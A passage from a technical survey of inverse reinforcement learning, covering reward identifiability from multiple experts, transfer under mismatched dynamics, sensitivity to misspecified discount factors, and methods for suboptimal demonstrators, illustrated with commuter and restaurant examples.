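Demonstrations from a second environment can replace an assumption about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner who chooses the environments in which the expert acts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) gave a condition under which demonstrations from two environments, or under two discount factors, are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned that condition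 into one that a computer can check easily.

They assume two entropy-regularised experts who share a reward but act in different environments, and a learner who knows both policies and both environments exactly. Each expert alone leaves a value function free. A reward that explains both must satisfy, for every state and action,

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′).

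These equations are linear in V₁ and V₂. With S states there are 2S unknowns, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The reward is therefore identified up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2S − 1. Equivalently, adding a constant must be the only change to the reward that is shaping in both environments.

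The commuter's two maps pass this test. On the old roads, she takes the town road on 15% of mornings and the motorway on 80%. Both lead to the office, so with λ = 1 the town road's reward must be 1.67 lower than the motorway's. Suppose someone also watches her when the town road loops back home, and she then takes the two roads equally often. Being home must make up for the 1.67, so its value is 1.67/0.9 = 1.86 higher than that of being at the office. If she also divides her time at the office equally among three activities, a trip on the motorway has a reward 2.23 higher than a step at the office, which could not be worked out from either map alone.

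We can also identify the reward in a single environment by observing two experts with different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that this works exactly when the dynamics meet the corrected condition for state-only rewards. On the original roads, we could not learn whether a patient and an impatient commuter like the office, because every road leads there. With the loop, the roads lead to different states, and observing the two commuters would be enough to identify the reward.

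If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, it is easier to identify when there are fewer features. But a variable that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather, makes full identification impossible, however many experts are observed. An expert who hates rain but can't change the weather behaves just like one who doesn't mind rain. This ambiguity doesn't matter for planning, because a reward that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to every policy's return. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a milder condition, under which a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a given third environment even if the reward is not fully identified.

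Environments can pass a rank test and still require an unrealistic amount of data. If the town road looped back home on only 1% of trips, the commuter's two maps would still pass, but the difference in value between home and office would change the log odds of her choice by only 0.9 × 0.01 × 1.86 = 0.017. Even if we knew her old habits exactly, we would need about 110,000 mornings of data to reduce the standard error to half of that.

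In a 2024 paper on reward transfer, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how different two sets of dynamics are. Their guarantee covers transfer to any new dynamics when there are two experts in sufficiently different environments, but only small changes in the dynamics when there is one expert. This fits the loop example, where a large change to one road reversed the best policy.

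### When the learner does not know the expert's dynamics

In the examples so far, the learner knows how the expert's environment works. A self-driving car might instead learn from recordings of another car that brakes and steers differently. Viano and colleagues measure this mismatch by the distance d, the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any state and action. They prove that the mismatch changes the return of a maximum-causal-entropy learner by at most

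γ R d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward. The comparison is with the same learner trained on an expert from its own environment.

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 90d. Any two returns differ by at most 20, so the bound is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.22, which corresponds to moving 11% of the probability to different next states. It guarantees a change of less than 1 only if d is below about 0.011. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, citing their example with the good and bad states. The loss in that example is γd/(1 − γ), a tenth of the bound when γ = 0.9, so the example confirms the bound's dependence on d but not its dependence on the discount factor.

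A learner may also have no policy that matches the expert's visits. Suppose the expert reaches a room with probability 0.9, but the learner's two actions reach it with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so no mixture of them gives 0.9. Viano and colleagues offer a rank test for whether matching is possible, but this case would pass it because the test allows negative probabilities (here −1.5 for the first action and 2.5 for the second). Passing the test is therefore necessary for matching the expert, but not sufficient.

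The robust method trains the learner against an opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the most harmful move available. In the example with the good and bad states, setting 1 − α to ε solves the problem because the opponent's interference then accounts for the expert's accidental visits to the bad state. The learner can therefore match the expert while choosing the good action every time, and the trained policy incurs no loss once the opponent is removed.

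Viano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of grid, where a random move replaced the intended one with probability up to 0.2 for the expert and 0.1 for the learner. The standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. When the mismatch was small, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main comparison used the best-performing α for each case, which a user would not know in advance. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to about half the estimated distance d.

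Training against an opponent protects against uncertainty about the dynamics, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case objective protects against uncertainty about the reward. The opponent varies the dynamics during training, but the method still fits a single reward and produces a policy for it. In the commuter's loop example, the planner knows both sets of roads exactly and is unsure only whether the commuter likes driving. Training against an opponent would not resolve that, because both rewards fit her behaviour however well the planner knows the roads. A worst-case method over rewards assumes that the planner knows the dynamics, so neither method protects a user who is unsure of both.

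### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Even with a settled rule for choosing the reward, errors in estimating it can affect the new policy. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this statistical problem in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using demonstrations from an expert in a source environment and records of transitions, without rewards, from the target environment.

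Hao and colleagues start by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy. In medicine, for example, the anchor could be giving no treatment, with a reward of zero in every state. This makes the reward unique, but it is another best-case selection rule. If we used the coast road and one office activity as the commuter's anchors and set both to zero, we would be assuming that she likes them equally, which her behaviour does not show. Hao and colleagues say explicitly that they study what happens after this choice.

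The usual modular approach estimates the source reward and then plans with it as if it were exact. Suppose the estimated source values q₁ do not quite satisfy their own equation and leave an error b₁. This error goes into the reward and then into the target values q₂. The coupled approach solves the equations for both environments together. Near the solution, this is equivalent to replacing the target equation's error b₂ with

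b₂ + (I − Π)(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹ b₁,

where P₁ gives the source transitions under the anchor policy and Π averages over that policy's actions. The added term cancels the effect of q₁ on b₂. A small error in fitting the source values therefore no longer shifts the target values in direct proportion, though errors in the estimated transitions still do.

Hao and colleagues prove that, under both approaches, the squared error in the target values falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data from each environment. Regret depends on the square root of that squared error, so its bound falls only as n^(−1/4), and halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The regret here includes an entropy bonus and uses the anchored reward, so the bound does not apply to a true reward that violates the anchor.

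Their experiment used a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and eight treatments. They changed how patients respond in the target environment and supplied 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The target temperature, which sets how random the policy is, took three values:

| Target temperature | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
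|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method estimated values far more accurately, but it reduced regret by only 1 to 4%. An error that raises the value of every treatment by the same amount does not affect which one looks best. The added accuracy could still matter to a hospital that wants to know how well a policy will work before using it. For someone who only has to choose a policy, the choice of anchor could easily matter more than the choice between these two methods.

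### The comparison that is missing

None of these transfer experiments compares the best-case, worst-case and average-case objectives on the same tasks by their regret under a known reward. Brown and colleagues tested all three kinds of method but did not change the dynamics. Zhou and Li's maze tests of PAGAR included no averaging method, and Lazzati and Metelli's grid simulations included no minimax policy.

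A researcher could test the methods directly on small grids by drawing many true rewards, simulating an expert for each, changing the transitions and measuring how much each method loses on average and in the worst cases. The result would depend heavily on how the researcher drew the rewards. In the hall with two buttons, rewards that depend only on the rooms would favour the state-only method, and rewards for pressing particular buttons would favour the centroid. A fair test would need both kinds of reward, with the results reported separately.

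## When the expert is not as assumed

All three objectives rely on the expert's true reward being in the feasible set. It can fall outside if the learner assumes the wrong model of the expert's behaviour, or misestimates the expert's policy from a short record of demonstrations.

### Which errors the models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner who assumes one model of behaviour while the expert follows another. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that explains the expert's policy under the assumed model. The model tolerates the error if every such reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. These are their results for an expert and a learner in the same environment:

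| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Softmax | any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong noise level β |
| Entropy-regularised | a wrong λ, and some others with no simple description | a wrong λ |

The commuter who occasionally detours onto both side roads shows why the optimal model is fragile. A learner who treats her as optimal must conclude that all three roads are equally good, so every policy has a computed worst-case regret of 0. But if she is really a softmax expert with β = 1, always taking the coast road has a regret of 2.77.

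The softmax model is safer, but it reliably identifies only the expert's favourite action. Suppose she takes the motorway on 80% of mornings and otherwise tosses a coin between the side roads, although she much prefers the town road. A softmax learner correctly infers that the motorway is best, but wrongly infers that the side roads are equally good. If the motorway closes, both side roads have a computed regret of zero under all three objectives. This agreement is not evidence that the model is right, because all three objectives use the same model.

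### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also showed that learners need the right discount factor and transition probabilities to guarantee the right optimal policies. They expected a small error in either to do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a distance between rewards that ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the distance between the learned reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

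The result for the discount factor requires some state where different actions have different consequences. The commuter's original map has none, because all the roads lead to the office. Suppose instead that the town road loops back home, and an observer sees her take the motorway 84% of the time. Under the softmax model with β = 1, the town road's long-run value is then 1.66 lower than the motorway's. Her discount factor is 0.9, and her true rewards are −9 for the motorway, −1.66 for the town road and 1 for each step at the office.

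The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95. With that figure, her true rewards would make the office worth 20 and home worth 10, and the town road would be 2.16 worse than the motorway. She would then take it 10% of the time instead of 16%, so the learner rejects her true reward. For any number v, the learner accepts a reward of

−0.95v for the motorway, −1.66 for the town road and 0.05v for each step at the office.

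If a planner uses one of these rewards with the correct discount factor, the motorway returns −0.5v and circling forever returns −16.6, so the planner sends her round the loop when v is above about 33. Under her true reward, this lowers her return by 16.6. If the learner had assumed a discount factor of 0.91, the planner would make this mistake only when v was above 166. But her behaviour puts no limit on v, so even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor leaves some accepted rewards that make the wrong policy optimal.

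Limiting v can help. If v must lie between −10 and 10, the planner chooses the motorway as long as the assumed discount factor is above about 0.73. A small error could still reverse the choice if she took both roads almost equally often, but with v limited she would lose little reward as a result. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't reflect the size of this loss because it rescales all rewards to the same size. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that small errors usually cause large losses. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, though the user then has to be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

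### What happens to each objective

The worst-case bound covers the true reward only if that reward belongs to the set. If the set instead contains a reward that differs from the true one by at most ε for every state and action, the same error term as for a single fitted reward gives a weaker bound:

Reg(π; r_E) ≤ max over r in F₁ of Reg(π; r) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

In the loop example, the closest accepted reward has ε = 0.25, so the user would have to add 5 to the computed worst case. This assumes that the bounded set contains that reward, which gives home a value of 5 and the office 15. The user doesn't know ε in practice, but could estimate it from a range of plausible discount factors.

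If the true reward lies outside the set, the average-case objective gives it no weight. A Bayesian learner that has seen few demonstrations still gives it some weight, but that weight shifts to wrong rewards as the demonstrations accumulate. After 300 observed choices, the commuter's true reward is typically about 90 times less likely than a reward that fits her behaviour under the wrong discount factor.

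Even when its assumptions about the expert are correct, a best-case learner has no bound on its regret in a new environment. If it assumes the wrong discount factor for a softmax expert, the reward it fits is also no longer guaranteed to give an optimal policy in the expert's own environment.

### Estimating the set from limited data

Even with the right model, the learner sees only a sample of the expert's choices. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the softmax and entropy-regularised models, a small error in the observed policy can mean a large error in the reward. For example, a softmax expert with β = 1 who is choosing between two roads takes the motorway 50.025% of the time if it is better by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if it is worse by 0.001. The two rewards rank the roads in opposite order, but an observer would need about four million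 choices to reduce the standard error to 0.025 percentage points.

Short records can also hide larger differences. If the commuter takes the town road on 15% of mornings and the coast road on 5%, there is a 22% chance that the coast road appears at least as often as the town road in a record of 20 mornings. With 100 mornings, the chance falls to about 1.5%. A learner who treats the observed frequencies as the true ones gets the wrong feasible set. If the motorway then closes, all three objectives can recommend the coast road with a computed regret of zero, although its true regret is 1.10.

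An estimate of the whole feasible set counts as accurate if it lies within a distance ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ. According to Lazzati and colleagues, an algorithm by Metelli and co-authors (2023) achieves this when the learner can query the expert's action and sample a next state anywhere in the environment. The number of queries grows at most with the square of the number of states. The 2023 paper also proves that, without further assumptions, the number of queries must grow with the size of the environment.

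Lazzati and colleagues show that simple rewards don't remove this requirement. Suppose the first of two actions earns the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and the second always earns 0. An expert who takes the first action everywhere could have any θ from 0 to 1. An expert who takes the second action in just one state must have θ = 0, because otherwise at least one of her choices would be a mistake. To tell these experts apart, the learner has to check every state, which is impossible if there are millions of them. The same lower bound applies if the expert may fall short of optimal by a stated amount.

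In 2024, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli showed that learners who can't explore may be unable to determine the feasible set even from unlimited records. Suppose nobody has ever driven the coast road, so the learner doesn't know whether it leads to the office or to a beach. A reward that puts a high value on the beach explains the commuter's choice of the motorway only if the coast road doesn't lead to the beach, so the learner can't tell whether that reward belongs in the feasible set.

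### Allowing the expert to fall short

One repair is to stop assuming that the expert is exactly optimal. The user states a range from L to U for the expert's regret and keeps every reward that satisfies

L ≤ J*(r) − J(expert; r) ≤ U,

where J*(r) is the best achievable return under r. With L = 0, this set contains all the rewards that make the expert optimal, as well as others. It does not require a formula for how often the expert makes each mistake.

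*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani et al., 2024) uses such limits for a different purpose. It combines demonstrations from an optimal agent with demonstrations from less capable experts, and shows that the additional experts can make the feasible set much smaller. In the restaurant example, the customer always orders dish d. Under one feasible reward she likes a as much as d and finds b worthless, and under the other she likes b as much as d and finds a worthless. Suppose a friend with the same tastes always orders a, and the waiter assumes that the friend's regret is at most 0.3. He can then rule out the reward under which a is worthless, because it would give the friend a regret of 1. But if his assumption about the friend's regret is wrong, he may have ruled out the true reward.

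### Scoring rewards by compatibility

The requirement to check every state seems excessive when the two experts differ in only one. If all S states are equally likely, treating the second expert as optimal under θ overlooks a loss of only θ/S. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score,

C(r) = J*(r) − J(expert; r),

which is the expert's regret under r. A lower score means that the reward is more compatible with the demonstrations. In their example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 0.01. A reward of 0 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 1. Neither belongs to the feasible set of an optimal expert, but the first is much closer to explaining her choice. If the expert's regret may lie between L and U, the score is instead the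 distance from her regret under r to that range.

The score depends on the reward's scale. Dividing the second reward by 100 makes it 0 for the muffin, 0.01 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and reduces its score to 0.01. It still ranks the muffin no higher than the soup, but it now scores as well as the first reward. A threshold on the score is therefore meaningful only if the user also fixes the scale.

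Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the score in two phases. It first explores the environment to learn its transitions. Then, for each reward that the user supplies, it estimates the best achievable return from the exploration data and the expert's return by averaging over the demonstrations. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. For n rewards with values between −1 and 1 in a task of H steps, the standard concentration inequality used in the proof gives

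8H²/ε² × log(4n/δ)

demonstrations as enough to keep the error in the expert's return below ε/2. (The paper prints 2 instead of 8, which would be right for rewards between 0 and 1.) With ten steps, ten rewards, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 21,000 demonstrations. If the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the bounds cover all such rewards at once and depend on d instead of the number of states. They are of order H³d/ε² for demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² for exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors.

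A worst-case learner can use these estimates to keep the true reward in the set. If every estimated score is within ε of the true score, accepting all rewards with an estimated score of at most Δ + ε keeps every reward with a true score of at most Δ and adds none above Δ + 2ε. Copying the expert in her own environment therefore has a regret of at most Δ + 2ε under every accepted reward. For learners that can't explore, Lazzati and colleagues define the best and worst scores consistent with the recorded transitions. A cautious learner should keep a reward if its best score is low enough, because the true transitions might give that score.

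### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. The user states a limit εₖ on the regret of each demonstrator k, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. The method fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. A policy's discounted visits also add up to 1, so no regret can exceed 1.

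Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge this set if the earlier limits stay the same. The paper proves that the set becomes strictly smaller if the new limit is below α/n. Here n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside those pairs. If n = 10 and half of the new demonstrator's visits fall outside those pairs, a new limit below 0.05 is enough.

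Another theorem bounds the largest regret that the truly optimal policy could have under any remaining reward. If d* lists that policy's visits, the bound is

min over averages of the demonstrators of { Σ |d(s,a) − d*(s,a)| + ε },

where d and ε are the averaged visits and limits. This is useful when some mixture of demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. Where none does, a third theorem gives a bound based on coverage. Roughly, for each badly wrong reward there must be a demonstrator whose limit rules it out. This requires limits close to the demonstrators' actual regrets, because a limit that is too generous excludes little.

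The experiments used the selection rule described earlier, which picks the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy had a regret of 0.389 under the learned reward. With 20 demonstrators, the regret fell to 0.043. The regret for maximum entropy barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a language model, each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

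These results support the method for choosing one reward, but are less informative about the set itself. The grid experiment allowed each demonstrator a regret of 0.1. If no state-action pair has a reward above 0.1, no policy can have a regret above 0.1, so all such rewards pass every test whatever the demonstrators do. The grid has 2,000 state-action pairs, which allows many such rewards, including some that reward only pairs no demonstrator visited. A worst-case learner would have to guard against all of them.

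The method also needs true upper limits on the demonstrators' regrets. When these are unknown, the paper recommends starting with high limits and lowering them while checking performance on validation tasks. This is a sensible way to tune a best-case method, but the final set may not contain the true reward.

### The price of a looser set

In the restaurant example, we can easily calculate how much the waiter loses by allowing for the customer's mistakes. Suppose she always orders d from a full menu of four dishes, and the waiter keeps every reward between 0 and 1 under which her regret is at most U. The table shows the smallest worst-case regret he can achieve, and the mean rewards when he weights the remaining rewards equally.

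| Allowed regret U | Smallest worst-case regret | Mean reward of d | Mean reward of each other dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average-case waiter keeps serving d as long as U is below 1, but the evidence for d weakens as U rises, so a modest prior preference for another dish could change his choice. The worst-case waiter serves d for the first three values of U. At U = 1, her orders rule out nothing, so he serves all four dishes equally often.

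For the commuter, a looser set changes the worst-case recommendation even on her original roads. If she is a softmax expert with β = 1, her detours lose her 0.39 on average, so an allowance of U = 0.39 is just enough to keep her true reward in the set. But the set then also contains a reward under which the motorway is 0.39/0.8 = 0.49 worse than the other roads, and one under which the coast road is 0.39/0.05 = 7.8 worse. The worst-case policy is now to copy her exactly, detours included, which has a largest regret of 0.39, while always taking the motorway could lose 0.49. A learner that assumes the softmax model would always take the motorway and, if the model is right, lose nothing.
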